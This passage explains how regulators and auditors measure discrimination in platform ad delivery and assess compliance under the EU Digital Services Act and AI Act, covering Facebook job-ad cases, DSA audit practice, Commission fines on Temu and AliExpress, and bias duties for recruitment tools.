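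But z doesn't measure how serious the gap is. With a million impressions for each advertisement, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would also be statistically significant, although no job seeker would notice it.

The other common figure is a ratio, here 40 / 48 = 0.83. This does not show that the result is acceptable, even under the rule of thumb used by enforcement agencies in the United States, which generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination in hiring. That rule compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from each group, whereas the 0.83 compares two advertisements. The nearest equivalent would compare women's and men's chances of seeing the *same* advertisement.

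The chances of a woman or a man seeing an advertisement depend on how many of each were online. Suppose 50,000 women and 50,000 men in the target audience used the platform that day, and nobody saw the same advertisement twice. The second advertisement then reached 8% of the women and 12% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. If 40,000 women and 60,000 men were online instead, it reached 10% of each group, a ratio of 1, and the first advertisement was skewed towards women.

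| Measure | Result | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the advertisements | 8 points | The platform delivered the two jobs differently |
| z | About 11 | Chance is a very unlikely explanation, if impressions are independent |
| Ratio between the advertisements | 0.83 | Women's share is about a sixth lower for the second job |
| Ratio of women's to men's chances of seeing the second job | 0.67 or 1 | Women had less chance than men, or the same chance, depending on who was online |

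An outside auditor usually can't calculate the last ratio because only the platform knows who was online. The paired design avoids this problem because the same people were online for both advertisements. With this design, however, the auditor can't tell which of the two the platform delivered unfairly.

Impressions are not really independent either. If each person saw the advertisement five times on average, 10,000 impressions represent only 2,000 people, and z falls to about 5. This gap would remain significant until the average viewer had seen the advertisement more than 30 times. A result just over the threshold, like the one on LinkedIn, could lose significance if each person saw the advertisement even a few times. Ali and colleagues counted people reached instead of impressions, which is better where the platform provides that figure. The auditor also needs a noise baseline, and can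 get one by running two identical copies of one advertisement.

EU law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination. Luetz (2026) points to Articles 2, 14 and 19 of the directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. The directive defines *indirect discrimination* as an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Once complainants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

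Statistics can help establish those facts, but judges decide how much they prove. In *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about protection from unfair dismissal in Britain, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the disputed condition, a gap of 8.5 percentage points and a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. This gives auditors a good reason to repeat a test over several months instead of buying more impressions in one week.

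### Facebook's job advertisements in Europe

In 2020, AlgorithmWatch repeated the work by Ali and colleagues, this time with European audiences. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran the tests that led to rulings. It placed advertisements for real jobs in six countries, four of which were either Ireland or outside the EU. In France and the Netherlands, the advertisements ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

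Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the advertisement for a mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the one for a preschool teacher. Ekklesia, a British think tank, also reports that in the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist, compared with 21% of those who saw one for a chef.

A gap of 76 points is far too large to attribute to who happened to be online. But chefs and receptionists need different qualifications, so this evidence resembles the 2019 experiment more than the paired one. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) also explains that Facebook requires advertisers to choose a campaign goal. A different goal might have produced a smaller gap.

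These weaknesses did not prevent a finding of discrimination. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against users by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, sets out the reasoning in steps:

- Showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate when it provides that service.
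- Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination.
- Meta failed to rebut the presumption.
- Meta has a duty to monitor how far its advertising algorithm promotes stereotypes, and to counteract this. It did not show that it had done so.

Meta had all the data that Global Witness lacked and could have shown, for example, how delivery differed among people with the same work experience. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the company acknowledged that gender can be part of the algorithm, and that the Institute found Meta had not refuted the risk of stereotyping. An outsider may therefore need only good evidence of a pattern, which the platform then has to explain.

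Meta declined to comment on the ruling. In 2023 it had responded that advertisers may not target job advertisements by gender, and that it restricts targeting for them in more than 40 European countries and territories. But the complaint was about delivery, which Ali and colleagues had shown in 2019 can be skewed even when the advertiser excludes nobody.

France's Défenseur des droits, a public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender, which amounts to indirect discrimination. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the Défenseur recommended measures to Meta's Irish and French companies to make job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta rejected the decision in early November, according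 to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Neither decision forces Meta to change its software. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told CNN that the decision could lead to a fine from the data protection regulator or an order to modify the algorithm. Global Witness complained that Meta had changed its system for job advertisements in the United States but not in the rest of the world.

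### Would the American correction work?

The American change followed a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements. Meta introduced a *Variance Reduction System*, which measures who has seen an advertisement and raises or lowers its bids to bring the audience closer to a target. The target is each group's share of all recent impressions among the people the advertiser selected. With only two groups, the "variance" is the distance from that target. If women's target share is 50% and they receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%.

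Meta must keep the gender variance below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without published targets.

In the 2025 study, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the correction switched on for one advertisement in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The variance by gender was already below 5% without the correction in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The team had to estimate the target from the corrected advertisements themselves, so the finding that these advertisements come close to the target is partly circular.

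The result for jobs is more worrying and doesn't depend on that estimate. The team ran an advertisement for a hair product, which Facebook tends to show to Black women, under different labels. The audience was 43% to 44% Black when the advertisement was labelled as housing, 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. Each version ran on only three audiences, and the test concerned race rather than gender. Even so, European regulators have good reason to demand results for job advertisements before accepting the American system as a remedy.

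They should also define success carefully. The settlement counts impressions rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass as perfectly equal. It also counts each advertisement equally, regardless of size. The rules on race allow 19% of the larger housing advertisements to miss the 10% limit. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, which the team used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore comply while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it does.

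The correction also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost per thousand people reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the correction narrowed the gap, but both groups saw less of the advertisement.

The team split the budget equally between groups and ran a separate advertisement for each. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Employers on Facebook can't copy the method, however, because Meta forbids gender targeting for job advertisements. The ban, which prevents employers from excluding women, also prevents them from making sure that women see the job. Meta would have to split the budget for them.

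A US public agency has tried a version of this on Google Search, where the rules allowed it. Corpus and Koenecke worked with the agency on advertisements for business support, which it wanted women and men to see equally often. Between April and November 2024, people whom Google labelled as male received more than their share of the advertisements. In early 2025 the agency divided its budget between users labelled male, users labelled female and a campaign that also included unlabelled users. This reduced the skew and cost less than stricter targeting would have. The study suggests that an advertiser with a modest budget can correct delivery if the platform allows it, although the advertisements studied were not for jobs.

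### Finding out who saw an advertisement

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an advertisement reached, based on what users say about themselves. It doesn't report race, and in 2021 LinkedIn reported neither race nor gender. Researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's name, address, gender and race. They uploaded a target list with only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half. If LinkedIn reported a viewer in a "male" county, that viewer was presumably a man.

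This workaround loses data. LinkedIn hid the location of very small groups of viewers, so Imana and colleagues could not assign a gender to 31% to 43% of impressions in the runs they describe in detail. On Facebook, about 10% of the deliveries that Ali and colleagues recorded by area fell outside the areas they had chosen, perhaps because people had moved house or were travelling.

Wrong gender labels usually shrink a measured gap, just as wrong content labels do. If 10% of men are labelled as women and 10% of women as men, a true gap of 8 points is measured as 6.4. Missing labels are harder to correct for, because the people without one may differ from the rest. Corpus and Koenecke note that users whom Google can't label are more likely to be poor or non-binary. An audit that leaves them out may miss the people whom the advertisement reaches least.

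In Europe, an auditor can use Facebook's own gender figures, as Global Witness did, but electoral rolls don't record race. Guessing ethnicity from surnames is error-prone. Both guessing ethnicity and uploading named people's details also raise data protection questions. This probably helps explain why the European cases concern gender.

Outsiders also can't run a real job advertisement on Meta with and without the American correction. Meta refuses housing, job and credit advertisements that lack the proper label, and the label turns the correction on. The 2025 study therefore advertised a hair product instead. Tests are also expensive to repeat. The 2021 study cost close to $5,000 and took several months to prepare.

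A platform could remove many of these obstacles by cooperating. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors privacy-protected access to the outputs of the algorithms used to calculate an advertisement's total value. In the Utrecht example, the auditor could compare the predicted click rates for women and men with similar work experience. If the predictions were equal but women still saw the job less often, competition from other advertisers would be the likely cause. Without access to these outputs, an auditor can show that two job advertisements are delivered differently but has to guess at much of the explanation.

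Access to a platform's summary figures is much less useful. Under the American settlement, Meta pays an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, to check compliance. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no test advertisements and receives no information about costs. It can find mistakes in Meta's arithmetic but is unlikely to discover that the totals are wrong.

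## How independent auditors and the Commission test platforms

An auditor under the Digital Services Act can demand logs, question engineers and experiment on a copy of the platform's system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits but leaves auditors a lot of freedom to decide how much they measure themselves. By comparison, Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's American advertising, sees only the totals that Meta supplies.

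### From contract to reply

1. *Choose an auditor.* The platform has to check that the auditor is independent and competent. Several firms can share the work, so an accounting firm may bring in specialists in recommender systems. Each firm must be independent, but they can pool their expertise. A firm that recently tested the platform's moderation as a consultant has sold it a non-audit service, which rules the firm out for a year. Auditing the platform's financial accounts doesn't count against a firm.

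2. *Sign a contract.* The contract lists the duties to audit, the timetable and a procedure for settling disputes. The auditor attaches it to the final report.

3. *Hand over information.* Before the audit starts, the platform describes its algorithms, its internal controls (the checks it runs on its own compliance) and the benchmarks by which it judges itself. The auditor can then request any other data it needs, including personal data. The platform must not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

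4. *Estimate the audit risk.* This is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion, and it determines how much evidence the auditor needs.

5. *Collect evidence.* Evidence may come from documents, databases, interviews or tests. It has to be relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's judgement, reliable.

6. *Reach a conclusion on each duty.* The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. The regulation doesn't express this as a percentage.

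7. *Answer the recommendations.* The platform's written reply, due within a month, must also describe any other steps it has taken in place of a recommendation it rejects.

Audit risk has three parts. *Inherent risk* comes from the service and the duty themselves, and is higher for a video app full of teenagers than for a map service. *Control risk* is the chance that the platform's own checks miss an error, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The regulation gives no formula, but financial auditors traditionally multiply the three:

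audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk at 80% and the control risk at 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion. The detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If the controls turn out to be useless, the control risk rises to 100% and the limit falls to about 6%, so the auditor needs more evidence. These percentages are judgements, and an auditor who wrongly trusts the platform's controls will collect too little evidence to discover the error.

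The auditor also sets a *materiality threshold*, the size of error that would change the conclusion. If a platform reports a million removals and the true number is 999,000, the error probably doesn't matter. A "feed without profiling" that still uses the viewing history of 0.1% of users is harder to dismiss, because on a very large platform that is tens of thousands of people.

The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 49 of 50 duties therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that meets none. Anyone comparing platforms should count the conclusions of each type and check which duties the negative ones concern. If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance either way, the report must explain why.

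### When auditors have to test an algorithm

The regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks" that an auditor uses to assess compliance. This covers both an experiment with hundreds of accounts and a quick check that a settings page has a particular button. The table applies the main procedures to an invented video app that promises to limit how many dieting videos it shows minors in a row.

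| Procedure | Example | When the auditor must use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an internal control | Give the company's alarm system a made-up run of 20 dieting videos and see whether it reacts | For every duty |
| Substantive analytical procedure (analysis of information to infer compliance) | Compare the logs with the design documents to see how often the limit took effect | For every duty |
| Test of compliance itself | Run accounts with a declared age of 14 and count the dieting videos they receive | If the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary |

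A recital goes further than the last row, stating that audit methods for algorithmic systems "should include tests", and mentions simulated environments, scraping and adversarial testing on the live service. But recitals only help to interpret a law and can't add duties to its articles, so an auditor who finds the paperwork convincing can finish the audit without measuring any feeds.

Reasonable doubts may come from the auditor's own scepticism, events during the audit, or outside sources such as the yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services. The list is not exhaustive, so a newspaper investigation or a university study could also count. Researchers who want an auditor to test something should send their findings during the audit. Auditors may also use work that vetted researchers have published.

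For the yearly risk assessment, auditors must examine how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to one country or language, and how it judged their probability and severity. They also check which scientific sources it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. In the fasting case, an auditor could ask for notes from any meetings with teenagers or eating disorder specialists.

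To assess a countermeasure, auditors have to compare how the platform dealt with the risk before and after introducing it. Such a comparison is easy to misread, because something else may have caused the change. Suppose a platform introduces a filter in February, and the share of fasting videos in girls' feeds falls from 6% in January to 4% in March. The filter may have worked, or people may have lost interest in dieting after the New Year. The auditor has the right to ask for the results of an A/B experiment, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

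### What auditors did in 2024

The first reports show how auditors used this freedom. Solarova and colleagues examined four of them, totaling about 180 pages and covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Two of the researchers read every report in full, and the team then compared the auditors' work on three subjects.

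| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations (Articles 27(3) and 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Lacked the evidence to assess the options' effect over the whole period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling (Article 28(2)) | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta had stopped advertising to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
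| Show no advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list of targeting options | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

On user control, only the YouTube audit reports a change in what the algorithm recommended, and it doesn't state how large the change was. A button that does nothing would also pass the Facebook and Instagram check. Researchers found that the "follow" button on TikTok's website had this problem.

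Relying on stated age misses minors who claim to be adults. If 300 of 1,000 fourteen-year-olds do so, the platform can pass the check and still show advertisements based on profiling to all 300. Meta has a reasonable legal defence, though. The ban applies only when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and under the same article of the Act, platforms need not process extra personal data to find out.

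The checks on sensitive data have a more serious gap. All three concern what advertisers may request, whereas Article 26(3) covers how the platform selects who sees an advertisement. An advertiser might choose all adults in Belgium as the audience for a diabetes clinic's advertisement, and the platform might then show it mainly to people who watch videos about living with diabetes. The advertiser would have used no forbidden keyword or targeting option. The experiments on job advertisements suggest that auditors should also examine ad delivery.

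Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that it could not assess something properly, while other platforms received positive ones although their auditors faced similar difficulties. KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender systems, while EY published no figures to support its claim about separating minors from adults on YouTube. If this pattern is common, a platform can miss out on a positive conclusion because its auditor is honest about what it could not assess.

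Four reports are too few to establish how common it is, since nineteen services published reports that autumn. KPMG audited only one of the four services, so the difference could come from the firm or from the platform. The researchers also read only the public versions, so some of the missing figures may be in confidential annexes. Outsiders cannot check whether the auditors did everything they described.

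The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions. Some overlap makes sense if Meta runs the same advertising tools on both services. But their feeds and users differ, so an auditor should have to show that one test is enough for both.

### Pornhub and the later audits

The clearest later disagreement between an auditor and its client concerns Pornhub, which again refused to introduce age verification across its whole site, according to Scott and Jahangir's December 2026 review of the new reports. Pornhub argued that age checks would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

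Researchers can test Pornhub's first argument when a country requires some sites to check ages. They can compare traffic to those sites and to unregulated ones before and after the change, using a country without such a rule as a control. But even a large move to other sites wouldn't show that leaving Pornhub open to children is an adequate measure, because children who visit it would still see the material.

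Pornhub kept its policy after receiving a negative conclusion, and received another a year later. An auditor can't fine its client or order it to change anything, so the next step is up to the Commission.

Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta declared them "fully integrated". Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of minors into crime. The guidelines give auditors a standard that wasn't written by the companies they audit. Auditors largely lacked such a standard in 2024. An auditor could, for example, use an account with a declared age of 14 to test each recommendation that Meta says it has integrated.

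How auditors handle generative AI will show whether they challenge a company's choice of risks. X acknowledges in its 2026 assessment that AI can make it cheaper to produce "synthetic intimate imagery", but treats this mainly as a problem of images made elsewhere. X is under investigation over sexualised images from its own chatbot, Grok. Since auditors must examine whether a platform has identified its risks appropriately, they have good reason to ask why X gave its own product so little attention. Google, by contrast, added risks concerning unhealthy relationships with chatbots and people who turn to AI when thinking about suicide.

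### The dispute over compliance audits

Critics object first that the platform chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the contract. Solarova and colleagues call this danger "audit capture" and complain that policymakers have overlooked alternatives such as rotating firms or publicly funded auditors. The Act limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform, but that is long enough to become dependent on a client. A firm that also carried out the previous audit must explain in its report how it has remained objective.

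FTI's second negative conclusion on Pornhub is evidence that an auditor can stand firm against the company paying it, but it doesn't show what happens in less public disputes. Public funding would address this conflict of interest more directly, and wouldn't have to cost taxpayers anything. The Commission already charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee, and a similar fee could pay auditors whom the companies don't choose.

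The objection about method is stronger. EY and KPMG worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts. Auditors using it inspect records, observe procedures, question staff, get confirmation from outsiders and repeat procedures to see whether they work. These techniques suit an approval process for invoices, which will probably work next month if it works today. But a recommender keeps learning from new data, so a check in March may reveal little about how it behaves in June.

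Auditors can fairly point out that the Act also covers complaint handling, advertisement archives, staffing and much else that test accounts cannot examine. Solarova and colleagues accept this and want measurements added to the traditional audit. The regulation also describes audits as only one of several sources for regulators. These points justify reading documents in an audit, but they give little reason to rely on documents to determine what a feed contains.

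Much of the work also lacks an agreed standard. The Act doesn't define "plain and intelligible language", for example, and auditors have to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Suppose a platform decides that it complies with Article 38 if users can reach a feed that doesn't use profiling in three taps. An auditor confirms that they can, but thinks the platform should also check whether viewing history still affects that feed. Under the regulation's guidance, such remarks about a benchmark lead to a "positive with comments" conclusion. An auditor more willing to challenge the platform could decide that the benchmark doesn't serve the purpose of the duty and issue a negative conclusion.

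Solarova and colleagues warn that detailed common standards could suit some platforms badly and soon be out of date. This is true of broad risks such as harm to civic discourse. But the Commission could easily set a common test for a narrow question, such as whether a feed ignores viewing history, and leave the rest to the auditors' judgement.

Critics also complain about auditors who give no opinion. When the evidence is insufficient, declining to give one is honest and much better than an unsupported "positive". KPMG, however, gave no opinion on the protection of minors because the Commission was investigating TikTok. An auditor may understandably not want to prejudge a case, but this left one of the most disputed subjects out of the audit. KPMG could still have published its measurements without a legal conclusion.

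### Adding simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that audits include behavioural tests with simulated users. For the ban on profiling minors for advertising, they would create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. Each account would search for and watch videos about its interest, such as gaming or fitness, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would count the advertisements that match the account's interest. If minors don't receive significantly fewer of these than adults, the team would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

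That rule would pass some platforms that profile minors and fail some that don't. Suppose 5% of advertisements would match an account's interest by chance. On one platform the share is 30% for adults and 15% for minors. The platform passes because the minors' share is clearly lower, even though that share is three times the level expected by chance. Another platform profiles nobody, so both shares are 5%, and it fails because they don't differ. A small study makes this worse, because it will often find no significant difference even where there is one.

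A large enough study would give the correct result for both platforms if it compared minors with different interests while they all watched the same neutral videos, as in the test for Article 28(2) described earlier.

Such tests take a lot of work. The auditor needs separate software for each platform and has to adapt it for each question. Repeating the TikTok study from Slovakia took nine person-months. An audit with 440 accounts, as in the fasting example, would need 8,800 hours of viewing if each account ran for an hour a day over 20 days. Programs can do the viewing, but somebody has to keep them running and label the results. The researchers also concede that scripted accounts behave artificially and that the results are hard to reproduce.

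The delegated regulation already allows auditors to experiment on live services, so the law doesn't need to change. Auditors would also have an advantage over outside researchers. A platform might treat an auditor's accounts in the test environment better than ordinary accounts, or the environment might be out of date. The regulation counts errors in a test environment as misstatements by the platform. An auditor can look for these errors by running the same accounts in the test environment and, unannounced, on the live service, then comparing the results.

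A sensible start would be to require such tests for the few duties that directly concern an algorithm's behaviour, such as the duty to offer a feed without profiling and the advertising bans. University teams that meet the independence rules could run these tests as subcontractors, while the accounting firm checks everything else.

### Evidence in the Commission's own cases

The Commission can collect evidence itself and impose fines. In three 2026 cases about risk assessments and countermeasures, it relied on rather different evidence.

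| | Temu | AliExpress | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Illegal and unsafe products | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |
| Status | Final decision on 28 May 2026, fine of €200 million | Final decision on 20 July 2026, fine of €550 million | Preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 |
| Study design | Test purchases, with customs and inspection data | Tests of which illegal products the site displays, recommends and advertises | Review of assessments, company replies, complaints and public evidence |
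| Missing from the company's assessment | Specific evidence about its own service; the role of recommenders and influencers | Moderators' workload; the role of recommenders and advertising; useful figures | Scammers' repeated tactics; a proper estimate of severity and probability |

An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu, the Chinese marketplace, on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had small parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

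The announcement gives no percentages and doesn't explain how the testers selected the products. If they chose chargers that looked suspicious, the failure rate would be higher than for chargers in general. Customs officers also tend to inspect goods they expect to be faulty, so their data may have the same bias. A reliable estimate of how often customers encounter faulty chargers would require a random sample weighted by sales.

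This matters less for the legal case than it would for a scientific paper. The Commission had to show that Temu failed to assess its risks diligently, and Temu could have ordered similar tests of its own chargers. The purchases didn't measure the recommender's effects, but the Commission objected that Temu had not properly examined how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products.

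Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, traces part of the case to complaints that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, filed in May 2024. In February 2025 BEUC published its own tests of toys from Temu. Some contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, which may damage reproductive health. Consumer groups had drawn attention to the risk before the Commission confirmed it with its own evidence.

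Temu considers the fine disproportionate and objects that the decision concerns its first assessment, not its current systems. The objection is only partly convincing, since the Commission also used an interim assessment from 2025. Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting its risk assessment. The Board then had a month to comment, and the Commission another month to decide. Three other parts of the investigation, including one on addictive design, were still open when the Commission announced the fine.

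The Commission's evidence in the AliExpress case came closer to an algorithm audit. Its staff found that the site recommended or advertised many illegal products to customers before removing them. *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, published by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports that AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected illegal products and had not realistically compared the number of moderators with their workload. Its single quantitative indicator didn't properly measure whether moderation kept such products from appearing or coming back.

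The tests show that the recommender and the advertising system displayed illegal goods. To measure how much these systems added to sales of those goods, the Commission would have needed a comparison, such as what customers find through search alone. It didn't need one for its decision, because the company had a duty to examine that question itself.

The Commission also found that the countermeasures didn't work:

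- illegal products stayed online for several weeks even after AliExpress had detected them;
- shops remained active after AliExpress had penalised them;
- sellers avoided stricter checks by listing goods in the wrong category;
- sellers easily got around the system for authorising branded goods, which had too few staff.

A document review would probably have missed most of this, because AliExpress had a penalty policy and an authorisation system. An auditor could test the category check by submitting, say, 20 harmless listings in the wrong category and recording how many appear on the site. If 18 appear, the auditor has learned far more about the check than from reading the policy.

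In the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that "scale is not an excuse". AliExpress replied that the fine did not account for its "sound risk management framework" and its improvements, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company had until 20 October to submit its plan, so the Commission's decision on it is due by about 20 December 2026. The Commission doesn't have to follow the Board's opinion. It accepted X's plan after further clarification, although the Board had considered some of the proposed measures insufficient.

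*Meta.* The investigation into scam advertisements has relied mainly on documents and complaints. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites public evidence, Meta's answers to the Commission's questions, and complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but doesn't mention any test by the Commission itself. The Commission concludes that millions of deceptive advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU.

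One example is a fake video in which a politician or celebrity appears to have grown rich from an investment. People who click usually reach a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details. The Commission believes Meta didn't sufficiently assess such repeated tactics or adapt its tools to detect the fake accounts behind mass advertising. It also believes Meta gave users poor ways to report scams.

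The Commission bases part of its argument on a comparison of Meta's first four yearly assessments. The risk appeared in all four and remained largely unchanged, from which the Commission infers that the company failed to learn from experience. Compliance auditors can make the same comparison, and so can outsiders, using the published versions. It takes little work and provides quite persuasive evidence about a company's diligence, but an unchanged risk doesn't prove that the countermeasures achieved nothing. Scammers may have increased their efforts at the same time, and there might have been far more fraud without Meta's measures.

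BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* draws on work by 13 consumer groups and quotes BEUC's director as saying that Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal". This could mean that Meta took down nearly 43% of the flagged ads or that it dismissed nearly 43% of the reports. The context suggests the second, but a regulator would need the number of reports, the number of removals and an independent judgement of which ads were scams.

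Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Compliance auditors examine the same duties every year, and one of them could have produced evidence much sooner with a simple test, such as reporting 200 known scam advertisements and recording what happened to each.

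## How bias is assessed under the AI Act

Most of the checking under the EU's AI Act happens before a system reaches its first user, and the company that built the system usually does it. Under the Digital Services Act, compliance auditors and the Commission examine platforms that people already use.

Under the AI Act, a company that sells software to score applicants' CVs and recommend the best candidates for interview is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. Both have duties, but the provider has far more. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties for recruitment tools and similar systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

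### Is the tool high-risk?

Annex III lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 4 covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A simple statistical model and a large language model fall under the same rules if employers use them for the same purpose.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but the CV scorer can't. Scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

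An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer has specified this, the employer is responsible for training data it has no right to see. The employer is then unlikely to be able to meet the Act's requirements, and a different tool would be a better choice.

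### Looking for bias before the sale

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. The CV company might require the selection rate for women to be at least 0.85 times the rate for men. Setting the figure in advance keeps the company from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results, but it can still choose a lenient one.

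Article 10 covers three kinds of data. A model learns from *training data*, and its developers use *validation data* to adjust it and *testing data* to measure the result. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the two provisions on bias. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine all three data sets for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under Article 10(2)(g), the provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the setting in which customers will use the system.

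The CV company might train its model on 50,000 old applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. If those recruiters often rejected women who had taken time off to raise children, the model can learn to mark down gaps in a CV, even if the data don't include the applicants' sex. The company could remove the information about gaps, or ask experts to reassess a sample of the old decisions and train the model on their answers. It would then have to retest the model, since part-time work may reveal similar information to a gap.

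Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. A single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. If a hiring tool is right about 90% of men and 80% of women, and four fifths of the test applicants are men, its overall accuracy is 88%. The technical documentation must therefore also give the tool's accuracy for the specific groups on whom employers will use it.

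The same article covers *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions. If the tool keeps learning from the interviews it recommends, it gets no data on how the women it rejected would have performed, so it can't correct its mistakes about them. The provider has to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, for instance by having employers interview a small random share of low-scoring applicants. This duty applies to systems that continue to learn after the sale. A provider that retrains its model once a year on customers' decisions creates a similar loop and should look for it when examining the new data under Article 10.

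### Documents, and who checks them

The provider records all this in technical documentation, which must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 17 also requires a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for testing, handling data, managing changes and assigning responsibility. Small companies can scale these procedures to their size, but they still have to look for bias.

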